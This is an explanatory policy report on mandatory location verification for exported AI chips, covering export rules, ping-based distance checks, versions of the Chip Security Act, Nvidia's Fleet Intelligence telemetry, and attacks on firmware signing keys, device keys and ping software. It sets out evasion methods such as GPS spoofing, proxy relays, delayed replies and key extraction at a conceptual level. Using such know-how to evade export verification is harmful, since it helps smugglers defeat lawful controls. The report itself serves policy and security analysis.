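# Cybersecurity Risks of Mandatory Location Tracking in AI Chips

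## What chip tracking is and who could attack it

Location verification is any method of checking that a computer chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. American lawmakers want it for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), because smugglers keep moving those chips into China in violation of US export rules. The Chip Security Act would require it for exported AI chips, and the House's annual defense bill now includes that act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Critics, most prominently the chipmaker Nvidia, say that tracking features would give hackers and hostile states a way to spy on chips or disable them. Supporters answer that chips' locations can be checked without creating that vulnerability. No government has yet run a mandatory system at scale, so both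 sides rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory attacks, prototypes and the failures of older systems.

### The chip and the export rules

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. The best known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. The export rules target these chips, not the graphics cards in gaming PCs (AI Frontiers, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). In a data center, the chip sits on a board, often with seven others, inside a server that also has an ordinary processor to run the operating system.

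An AI chip's driver is software that runs in the server's operating system, hands work to the chip and reads back results and conditions such as temperature. Its firmware runs beneath the operating system, on the chip or board itself. A modern AI chip accepts new firmware only if it is signed with the manufacturer's secret key. The manufacturer can therefore rewrite the firmware, but the server's owner normally can't, despite being able to swap the driver, cut the network cable or open the case. Much of the argument over tracking is about this difference in control.

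The Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says the rules are partly meant to keep China from using commercial advances in chips and AI for military purposes. They are not a total ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government. But since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by the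 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion as the reason. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid.

Diversion is easy partly because chips change hands so often. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and others from small resellers supplied by distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew of its plan.

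The scale of smuggling is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Publicly alleged cases add up to the equivalent of a little under 300,000 H100s. Two of them, involving Super Micro employees and the Singapore company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of that total, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. The rest of the estimate depends on what share of smuggling becomes public, which Epoch AI can only place between 10 and 80 percent. Even the low end of the estimate is a lot of chips, which is why BIS and Congress looked for something better than paperwork.

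### Ways of locating a chip

The oldest method is inspection, in which an inspector visits the data center or watches over video and compares the chips' serial numbers with export records. Avellar and Grunewald describe a variant called the random return request, which gives the owner a day or two to ship a chosen chip to a nearby US embassy. Inspections take a lot of labor, and people can stage them. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege the conspirators sent the real servers to China and showed US inspectors dummies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the dummies were non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

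Data centers use inventory software to catalog their own machines. A verifier who reads the catalog sees only what the operator's computers report, and a dishonest operator can edit that report.

Satellite positioning (GPS) is precise to within 3 to 100 meters, but the chip would need a receiver, and the signals often fail to penetrate data-center walls. The chip would also have to rely on whatever signal it receives, even a fake one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Network topology infers the chip's location from its internet address, the wifi networks in range, and the nearest cell towers. It can place a device to within 50 to 500 meters in a city, but a proxy server that relays the chip's traffic through another country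 can falsify the result. IAPS mentions one such trick that cost under $120.

The remaining method is the ping, in which a landmark server (a trusted server at a known position) sends the chip a message and times the reply. This locates the chip only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but the result depends more on physics than on the owner's honesty, and the method probably needs no new hardware. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that only pings and physical inspections met his team's criteria.

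US authorities have also secretly hidden trackers in some chip shipments, according to Reuters reporting described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers are separate from the chips and travel with the cargo. They can track a shipment even while its chips sit in a warehouse, without the power or network connection they need to answer pings.

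### What a ping proves

Suppose a landmark in Singapore sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its device key, a secret stored only in that chip, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the landmark uses the round-trip time to estimate how far away the chip is. This reply is a simple form of attestation, a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and, in fuller versions, the state of its software.

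Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the signal spent at most *t*/2 traveling each way, so the greatest possible distance in kilometers is

*D* = 200 × *t*/2 = 100 × *t*

A reply after 12 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,200 kilometers of the landmark. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a round trip over that distance would take 26 milliseconds even through perfectly straight, empty fiber.

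A smuggler could try to reply faster by using radio, which travels at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. Even at that speed, a signal can reach only 1,800 kilometers away and return in 12 milliseconds, well short of the distance to Shenzhen. Any reply in under about 17 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out whatever equipment the owner has. If the reply takes between 17 and 26 milliseconds, the verifier can rule Shenzhen out only by assuming that the signal went by fiber. IAPS worries about dark fiber, private lines that anyone can lease and that avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. Dark fiber is a real problem for schemes that estimate distance from typical internet delays, but it can't make a reply arrive sooner than a limit that already assumes a straight line with no traffic.

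An owner can add delay but cannot remove it. If the owner of the Singapore chip holds each reply back until 40 milliseconds have passed, the circle grows to 4,000 kilometers and includes Shenzhen. The check then no longer clears the chip, though it doesn't place the chip anywhere in particular. IAPS suggests treating every late reply as a failure to clear the chip. Schemes that combine several landmarks to estimate a position are easier to mislead. In one experiment that IAPS cites, researchers moved the estimate by up to 1,000 kilometers by delaying replies, with a 74 percent chance of escaping notice.

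A chip that is where it should be can also reply late, because internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava. By the formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of 35,600 kilometers. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location. IAPS expects that under the strict speed-of-light limit the check would often fail to clear nearby chips, perhaps more than half the time. A slow reply is therefore at most a reason to send someone to check, although a fast one is close to proof that the chip is nearby. The check is even harder near borders. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometers from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so telling them apart would require replies within one millisecond.

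A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's cloud customers or an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects, and a ping would give the same location in either case.

### Four functions under one name

"Tracking" in this debate can mean any of four things, and they carry very different risks.

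| Function | What it does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Tells a verifier roughly where the chip is | A device key and a way to answer a challenge |
| Telemetry | Automatically sends someone else data on the chip's state or use | Software that reads the chip, and an outgoing connection |
| Geofencing | Makes the chip refuse or limit work outside permitted places | A location result that the chip trusts, and a built-in control that can restrict it |
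| Remote shut-off (kill switch) | Lets someone other than the operator disable the chip | An incoming command that the chip obeys |

People on every side of the debate conflate locating a chip with restricting or disabling it. China's cyber regulator complained in 2025 that Nvidia's chips have "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology", a statement reproduced in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, published by Semiconductor Engineering, lists geofencing beside GPS and pings as a way to track chips, but a geofence acts on a location that some other method has supplied. Supporters also conflate the two when they argue, as AI Frontiers reports, that iPhones already contain location features and that owners can even disable a stolen phone. The comparison is meant to reassure,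 but it includes a remote shut-off as well as a location check.

The ping in the Singapore example returns only a signed number. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that such a system would reveal nothing about what goes on inside the chip. That is fair for a bare location check, but not for telemetry, such as Nvidia's opt-in Fleet Intelligence software sends, which reports on the machine. Geofencing and shut-off go further by giving somebody power over whether the chip works. IAPS presents "region locking", which disables a chip whose location nobody can verify, as a step that regulators could add later. AI Frontiers notes that secure geofencing may need more extensive changes to the chip than a location check does.

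The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if there were credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would address concerns about government surveillance, but a hacker who wants a map of the world's AI chips would then target the companies' servers.

### Two kinds of attack

Security engineers usually classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. A tracker that leaked the location of a company's chips would breach confidentiality, and one that exposed the AI models or customer data on them would breach it far more seriously. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or software without authority. Fake firmware and false entries in a location record both violate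 it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A forged shut-off command would reduce availability, as would a geofence error that shut down a chip for leaving Malaysia when it was still there.

Those headings describe the damage but not who is attacking whom. The phrase "security of chip tracking" covers two separate problems. In the first, the chip's owner deceives the regulator by getting the tracker to record a false location. The owner has the chip in hand, controls the server and the network, and can spend months on the attack. In the second, an outsider uses the tracker to steal the owner's data or stop the machine. The outsider usually can't touch the chip and has to attack over the network, through the manufacturer's update system or with a stolen signing key.

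Evidence about whether smugglers can evade chip tracking is often treated as evidence about whether attackers can exploit it. IAPS sorts adversaries into three classes by their resources and their fear of getting caught. All three are trying to evade a location rule, including the most dangerous, a rogue state that doesn't mind discovery. None is a spy agency trying to break into a lawful customer's data center. So when IAPS finds that a method resists spoofing, that is little evidence that the method is safe to install. Evidence that a method can be spoofed is similarly limited. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the keys stored on a chip. A smuggler could then put them in a machine in Singapore and have the machine answer for a chip in Shenzhen. That would defeat the location check, but it wouldn't by itself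 let a stranger control the chip.

Critics of location verification often cite the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in backdoor, meaning a way to bypass normal security controls. It is a fair warning about features that give outsiders access, but it has no bearing on whether a smuggler can fake a chip's location in a ping-based check.

Some weaknesses help both dishonest owners and outside intruders. A flaw in the firmware that answers pings might let an owner forge replies and also let an intruder into the chip. If a chip with a GPS receiver only reports its position, an owner can use a $200 transmitter to send it fake signals and deceive the regulator. If the chip also has a geofence, an outsider with the same transmitter might be able to make a lawful owner's chip lock itself. Measures that stop owners from cheating also make it harder for honest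 owners to protect themselves from intruders. Designers put the check in firmware and the key inside the chip, where the owner can't alter either. An owner who later learns that the feature has a security flaw can't remove the feature, and must wait for the manufacturer to send a fix or take the chip off the network, which will make it fail its location checks.

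## What the proposed law and Nvidia's own software require

Owners can't remove a flawed tracking feature that is built into a chip, but the Chip Security Act might not require one. The original bill of May 2025 would have required a location feature on every exported AI chip within six months. Later versions would allow periodic visits from an inspector instead. Nvidia has made its own monitoring software compulsory for some customers abroad, and it reports much more than location.

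### The bill's progress

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced an almost identical bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a week later. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text dated July 15, changed much of the House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own replacement 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

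Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so sponsors like to attach other measures to it. The House passed its version of this year's bill by only 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In early December, Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He chairs the Senate Banking Committee, to which the Senate had sent Cotton's bill.

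The negotiated defense bill, the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It contains the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report drawing on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill on December 9, with final votes in both chambers to follow. The June amendment by Huizenga, the act's chief House sponsor, gives his version of the act at that time, but the negotiators were free to change it, so the December bill's terms may differ.

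### What would go on the chip

The 2025 bills defined the chips they covered by export classification number, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. They made no exception for chips meant for use outside data centers. The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, and it excludes ordinary server processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States.

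The bigger change is that the U.S. House draft of July 2025 doesn't require every covered chip to have something put on it. Cotton's bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification before export. A chip security mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, so a ping program would have been enough, but it had to be on the product. The House draft replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by", extended the deadline to a year, and listed examples of acceptable mechanisms, some of which put nothing on the chip.

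The committee text of March 2026 moved further from tracking. Its central requirement is a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Huizenga's June amendment has the same requirement and defines those destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any others the Secretary adds. An exporter would therefore need to know only that a chip isn't in one of those countries, not where it is.

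The June amendment names three acceptable mechanisms and leaves room for others:

- Someone can audit or inventory the chips periodically at the customer's approved site.
- An American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, can state periodically that it has accounted for all its chips. An American company must also show that it keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal.
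- A trusted landmark server can ping the chips, using secure software or firmware.
- The Secretary can accept any other mechanism that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the amendment are company statements made by a person, not by a chip with a device key. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee text, uses the clearer phrase "legal attestations".

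An audit or a signed statement gives hackers no new way into the chip, but it may be easier for smugglers to defeat. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a dishonest operator could hide violations before the auditors arrive. Such an operator might set up dummy servers, like those in the Super Micro case.

Commerce would decide which mechanism applies to whom, and could vary the requirement by region and company. An American cloud company in Malaysia might send in a signed statement while a Malaysian competitor had to install ping firmware. The choice matters most for air-gapped data centers, which their owners keep off outside networks for security, because a ping requirement would force them to open a connection. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety's lobbying group, CAIS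 Action Fund, responds that these sites could use audits or certifications instead. Commerce would have to agree, because neither the July draft nor the June amendment gives the operator a right to choose.

The act also limits what Commerce can require to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs the Secretary to mandate a location feature that needs physical hardware changes. A check on the chip itself would probably have to come as software or a firmware update, through channels that manufacturers already use.

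### Reports and records

The U.S. Senate bill of 2025 required a company with an export license to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the place on the license, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The committee text of March 2026, in the passage that Rehman quotes, instead requires the company to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The June amendment has the same trigger, but under it Commerce's final rule "may include" the duty to report and does not have to.

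The change in wording makes a large difference when a ping gets a slow reply. Suppose a lawful chip in Singapore answers after 40 milliseconds because its traffic took a roundabout route. The delay isn't credible information that the chip has moved, so the 2025 bill would have required no report. But the ping also hasn't confirmed that the chip is outside China, so under the newer wording the company would have to resolve the doubt or report it. Slow replies may be common, so honest operators could spend a lot of effort on false alarms unless Commerce accepts other evidence.

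The newer trigger also makes the CAIS Action Fund's assurance outdated. The Fund said companies would keep location data to themselves unless they had credible evidence of wrongdoing, which fairly described the reporting duty in the 2025 texts. Even those texts allowed the Secretary to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad. The June amendment retains that power and extends the duty to supply the information from license holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

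A government record of where the world's exported AI chips are and who uses them would be valuable to a foreign spy agency or a saboteur. The record would exist even if every company chose audits and no chips were pinged. The June amendment requires Commerce to ask the public how companies should share such information securely, but it sets no security standard for the record. Rehman, by contrast, would make the record compulsory because it could help verify a future AI treaty.

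### Protection against new weaknesses

Cotton's bill required the location check to be in place within 180 days, but didn't require anyone to examine it for weaknesses first. The study it ordered of whether new mechanisms might introduce "new vulnerabilities" into chips covered only a second round of mechanisms that Commerce might add later. For that round, the bill directed the Secretary to "prioritize confidentiality", which covers data leaks but not forged firmware or a chip that stops working.

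The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 gives security more attention, though the order of events is still odd. It sets out these steps:

| Time after the act becomes law | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Begin an assessment of possible mechanisms |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
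| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess possible enhancements, including any new vulnerabilities they could introduce |

Commerce must consult cybersecurity experts during the opening assessment and use their comments to align the mechanisms with best practice. But the four stated tests for the mechanisms it recommends do not include security. The mechanisms must detect smuggling, be technically feasible, be cost-effective and preserve American technology leadership. The explicit analysis of new vulnerabilities comes a year after the original mechanisms take effect and concerns the enhancements. Engineers outside government would have about three months between the proposed regulations and the final rule to find a flaw in the plan.

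Commerce would not have many people for this work either. CBO estimates that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees at BIS, costing a total of $12 million through 2031. Their listed tasks are finishing regulations, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and writing reports, with no mention of testing firmware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology review the technology before any mandate. Neither the 2025 bills nor the June amendment assigns the institute that review.

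The act leaves most of the important security decisions to Commerce and the manufacturers. The 2025 bills and the June amendment contain no rules on who runs the landmark servers, who holds the signing keys, how quickly a manufacturer must fix a flaw, or whether outsiders may inspect the code. The June amendment's waiver wouldn't help much in an emergency, because to use it the Secretary must find, among other things, that competition from foreign chips is a problem that export powers haven't solved, and must give Congress 30 days' notice. A serious flaw in the ping firmware wouldn't meet those conditions, so Commerce would have to switch to another mechanism or change its rule.

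### The kill-switch clause and section 4(b)

Supporters of the act often say that it bans kill switches. They rely on a clause that first appeared in the U.S. House draft of July 2025 and appears in slightly different form in the June amendment. Under the June wording, nothing in the act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully" was not in the July draft, so a mechanism that weakened security a little would now fall outside the clause.

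The CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause when it writes that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. The clause means that the act doesn't order the Secretary to require a kill switch. It doesn't make kill switches illegal or stop Nvidia from building one. The same part of the June amendment preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers under existing export law. Still, if Commerce required a geofence and had only this act to justify it, a chipmaker could cite the clause in court as good evidence that Congress had not wanted one.

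Cotton's bill had no such clause. Section 4(b) instead ordered a study, due within a year, of the "feasibility, reliability, and effectiveness" of several methods. These included workload verification, which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The bill didn't define "modify the functionality". CSIS gives "functionality throttling" as an example of what the study could cover, and the bill's wording is broad enough to include a geofence or a complete shut-off too. If the Secretary judged a method appropriate, Commerce had to require it within two years of finishing the study, without another vote in Congress.

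A mechanism for restricting "illicitly acquired" chips would have to be built into every exported chip, because a manufacturer can't know at the factory which ones smugglers will get hold of. Lawful customers would have to trust that nobody could use it against them.

The July 2025 draft dropped workload verification and the phrase "modify the functionality", and Huizenga's June amendment doesn't restore them. A critic who warns of a study into disabling chips and a supporter who cites the kill-switch clause can therefore be quoting different versions of the Chip Security Act. The June amendment still keeps a catch-all that lets Commerce examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. A future Secretary could study shut-offs under that provision, though the act wouldn't require it.

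### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in late 2025 as an optional maintenance tool that data-center operators could use to find failing hardware and get more work out of their chips. It became generally available in May 2026 and now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026), an article from the Russian security news site SecurityLab.

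The customer installs an agent, a program that runs on the server and sends telemetry to Nvidia's cloud. The data include each chip's temperature, power use, workload level and memory condition, along with details of drivers and network connections. The agent is open source, so customers can read what it is meant to collect, but the code doesn't show what Nvidia does with the data afterward.

Nvidia's service compares each GPU's attestation with known good values to stop an operator from passing off one chip as another. Antipov writes that this works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100 and H200. For Hopper chips, Nvidia has to rely more on what the owner's server reports. The owner controls that server, and a dishonest owner could change the agent because its code is open source.

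Nvidia hasn't disclosed exactly how the software works out a location. Company representatives have described estimating a chip's position from delays in its communication with servers. Outsiders can't judge how well Fleet Intelligence would detect smuggling without knowing whether Nvidia applies a strict distance limit or only estimates a position.

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and unable to switch off a GPU remotely. If so, someone who broke into Nvidia's cloud service could see customers' data but couldn't use the agent to shut down their chips. An update could change this, but an open-source agent at least gives customers a chance to notice. Read-only access can also reveal more than a bare ping would. The CAIS Action Fund observes that power patterns could show when a company is training an AI model.

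On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will use the software's data to check that they are following American export rules. The company set this requirement itself, independently of the Chip Security Act, although the announcement came less than two weeks after new Commerce Department rules took effect. Physical inspections will continue. Nvidia hasn't said when chips it has already sold must join, or whether it can track older generations. It has announced nothing similar for owners of its GeForce gaming cards.

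Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also promised to share information with the US government, but did not specify whether that included telemetry from Fleet Intelligence. A foreign cloud company that installs the agent therefore has to consider that American officials might also see the data it shares with Nvidia.

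Smuggled chips are unlikely to report from Shenzhen, so a chip's failure to report may be the useful signal. If a provider bought 10,000 GPUs and only 6,000 report, Nvidia can ask about the other 4,000. But those chips might be switched off or in storage. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that missing reports alone therefore aren't reliable evidence of diversion.

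Nvidia has defended such software by saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", a line that the CAIS Action Fund quotes back at the company. That defense is weaker now that the software is compulsory, because a provider that objects to the telemetry can't decline it and still meet Nvidia's terms. The Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause wouldn't restrict those terms, since it limits only what the act directs the government to require. Commerce might also accept Fleet Intelligence as one of the "other mechanisms" under the June amendment. Customers could then be sending full telemetry to comply with a law that requires only a check on whether their chips have gone to China.

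The table compares these texts and the software on the four functions that people call tracking. "Location check" here means a check that the chip itself responds to, not an audit. "Not required" means the kill-switch clause prevents the act from being read as requiring the function, but doesn't ban the function.

| Text or product | Location check | Telemetry | Geofencing | Remote shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
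| Senate and House bills, May 2025 | Required, in software, firmware or hardware | Studied, as workload verification | Studied, on a broad reading of "modify the functionality" | Studied, on the same reading |
| House draft, July 2025 | Permitted; audits or company statements can replace it | Not mentioned | Not required | Not required |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | Permitted; audits or company statements can replace it | Not mentioned, but possible as an "other mechanism" | Not required | Not required |
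| Fleet Intelligence, as an optional tool | Included, by an undisclosed method | Included | Excluded if the agent is read-only | Excluded, according to Nvidia |
| Fleet Intelligence, for AI cloud providers abroad | Required by Nvidia | Required by Nvidia | Excluded if the agent is read-only | Excluded, according to Nvidia |

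## How location tracking could be attacked, part by part

Suppose Commerce chooses pings over audits and approves a system that can report a chip's location but can't slow or stop the chip. Supporters and critics disagree about how much danger even this limited version would add. Tao Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", meaning new points where an attacker can try to enter, deceive or disrupt a system. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn the locations of chips in sensitive government, military, business and infrastructure systems, and might also use the flaw to disable those chips.

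An attacker could target the channel that delivers firmware updates, the software that answers pings, the device key, the landmark servers or the database of results. The danger and the victim are very different in each case.

### One check from start to finish

An anonymous implementation plan, which builds on the 2024 IAPS report and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how a check would run:

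1. The owner's server opens an encrypted connection to a landmark. Most AI chips can't manage a network connection themselves, so the server's ordinary processor does it for them.
2. The landmark and the chip prove their identities to each other with certificates. The chip's certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that a particular device key belongs to a particular chip.
3. The landmark sends its challenge. The server's processor passes it to the chip, which signs it, and then returns the signed reply.
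4. The landmark times the exchange by its own clock. It also gives the chip's network address to other landmarks near the claimed location, which take their own measurements. Each typically takes 20 and keeps the fastest, because congestion can only add time.
5. The landmarks sign their distance estimates and combine them.
6. The manufacturer or regulator adds the result to the chip's record, and flags the chip only if suspicious readings continue for hours or days.

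The result is reliable only if the chip alone holds its device key, the landmark is where its operator says it is, the landmark's clock is right, and nobody alters the record afterward. The landmark must also time the same reply that carries the signature. If it checked the signature first and then timed a separate, unsigned ping, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer the ping while the chip signed from Shenzhen. Under the anonymous plan, the server's processor may only relay messages that the chip has signed, and must never copy the chip's credentials or use them remotely. Newer products that put the chip and this processor side by side make them harder to separate.

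### The update channel and the signing key

Manufacturers would probably deliver the ping feature as a firmware update. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and each chip checks the signature with the matching public key. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the same arrangement for digital licenses that would unlock a chip's computing power. The license provider keeps the secret key, and every chip stores the public key in memory that its owner can't alter. An attacker gains nothing by taking a chip apart to read the public key, because that key can confirm signatures but can't create them. But every chip with that public key will accept anything signed with the matching secret key.

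An attacker needs the signing key, or enough access to the manufacturer's systems to make them sign malicious firmware. The attacker also needs a way to deliver the firmware, such as administrator access to the victim's servers or control of the manufacturer's download service. With both, the attacker could control the chip from beneath the operating system, copy the AI models on it, forge its location replies or stop it from working. The owner would suffer most, but the regulator could also no longer trust the chip's replies. The attack breaks the assumption that only the manufacturer can produce firmware that the chip accepts.

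A stolen signing key is far more dangerous than a stolen device key. A device key identifies one chip, so a smuggler who wants decoys for 10,000 chips has to extract 10,000 keys, whereas one signing key could endanger every chip in a product line. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. The theft of a signing key is plausible, since hackers stole code-signing certificates from Nvidia in 2022.

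Even without the key, an attacker might be able to reinstall an old version of the firmware that has a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Firmware needs protection similar to what O'Gara and colleagues proposed for licenses, where each license is numbered and the chip refuses any number lower than the last it accepted.

All of these attacks are already possible against GPUs without location tracking. A tracking mandate would mainly reduce the owner's freedom to refuse an update. A cautious operator can now wait until others have tried a new version, or go years without updating an isolated cluster. If an export license required up-to-date ping firmware, waiting would carry a legal risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that older chips could also keep a flawed tracking feature long after it had been fixed in newer models. Manufacturers can repair most firmware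 remotely, but Baker and colleagues note that the part stored in read-only memory can't be changed.

### The software that answers the ping

For each reply, a software agent on the server handles the network connection, and firmware in the chip signs the challenge.

To take over the agent, an outsider needs a flaw in how it handles incoming messages or a way to tamper with its updates. The attacker's gain depends on the agent's privileges. An agent with administrator rights could give an intruder the whole server, including the models and customer data on it, while one that may only pass a number to the chip would give an intruder very little. Nvidia's assurance that its own agent is read-only applies only to the program as Nvidia wrote it. An intruder who took it over could try anything the server's operating system allowed the agent to do. One flaw would put the owners of every server running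 the same version at risk, if the attacker could reach the server.

A corrupted agent is much less of a threat to the regulator. The agent doesn't hold the device key, so it can delay or discard a reply but can't forge one, and it can't make a signal from Shenzhen arrive sooner. Even a smuggler who completely rewrote the agent would still need the right chip nearby, or its key. Regulators can therefore let owners control the ping software, as the CAIS Action Fund promises, and let them inspect, restrict or even replace the agent without giving up the location check.

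The chip's firmware needs more protection. An attacker usually has to break into the server first, because the GPU isn't directly on the network. A firmware flaw might then expose the device key or the chip's memory, which would harm both the regulator and the owner. Such a flaw breaks the assumption that a request for a signature can produce only a signature. The 2024 IAPS report therefore calls for a "limited interface" between the part of the chip that answers challenges and everything else, and suggests that the security modules already in Nvidia and AMD chips could serve this purpose. Firmware can easily check a short random number before accepting it, but a general-purpose management protocol with dozens of commands would be much harder to implement correctly.

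### The device key

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting the chip's private key the main security issue in remote location checks. If an attacker copies the key, a signed reply no longer proves that it came from the chip named in the certificate. Researchers have extracted keys from some dedicated security processors, and a smuggler would have unlimited time with the hardware. Tee and Happel suggest that ion beams and laser microscopes might extract keys from a GPU. They add that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing system, which holds the keys, to resist advanced physical attacks.

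A smuggler who extracts a chip's key could use a decoy to answer location checks for that chip after moving it, deceiving the regulator. Each key works for only one chip, which limits the attack as long as the smuggler has to extract each key by hand. But if a firmware flaw let ordinary software read the keys, a smuggler could steal them from a warehouse full of chips with little effort. CSIS notes that the draft Chip Security Act it examined doesn't say how anyone would verify locations if an attacker compromised the secure area inside the chip.

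Attacks on location tracking could also harm chip owners and their customers. Confidential computing lets a company run work on a rented GPU that the GPU's owner can't read. Before sending its data, the company asks for an attestation that the chip is genuine and properly configured. A machine with an extracted key might pass that test. If location checks reuse the same keys, smugglers will have a new reason to extract keys that also protect bank and hospital data. A separate key for location replies would reduce the danger, as long as extracting one key didn't reveal the other.

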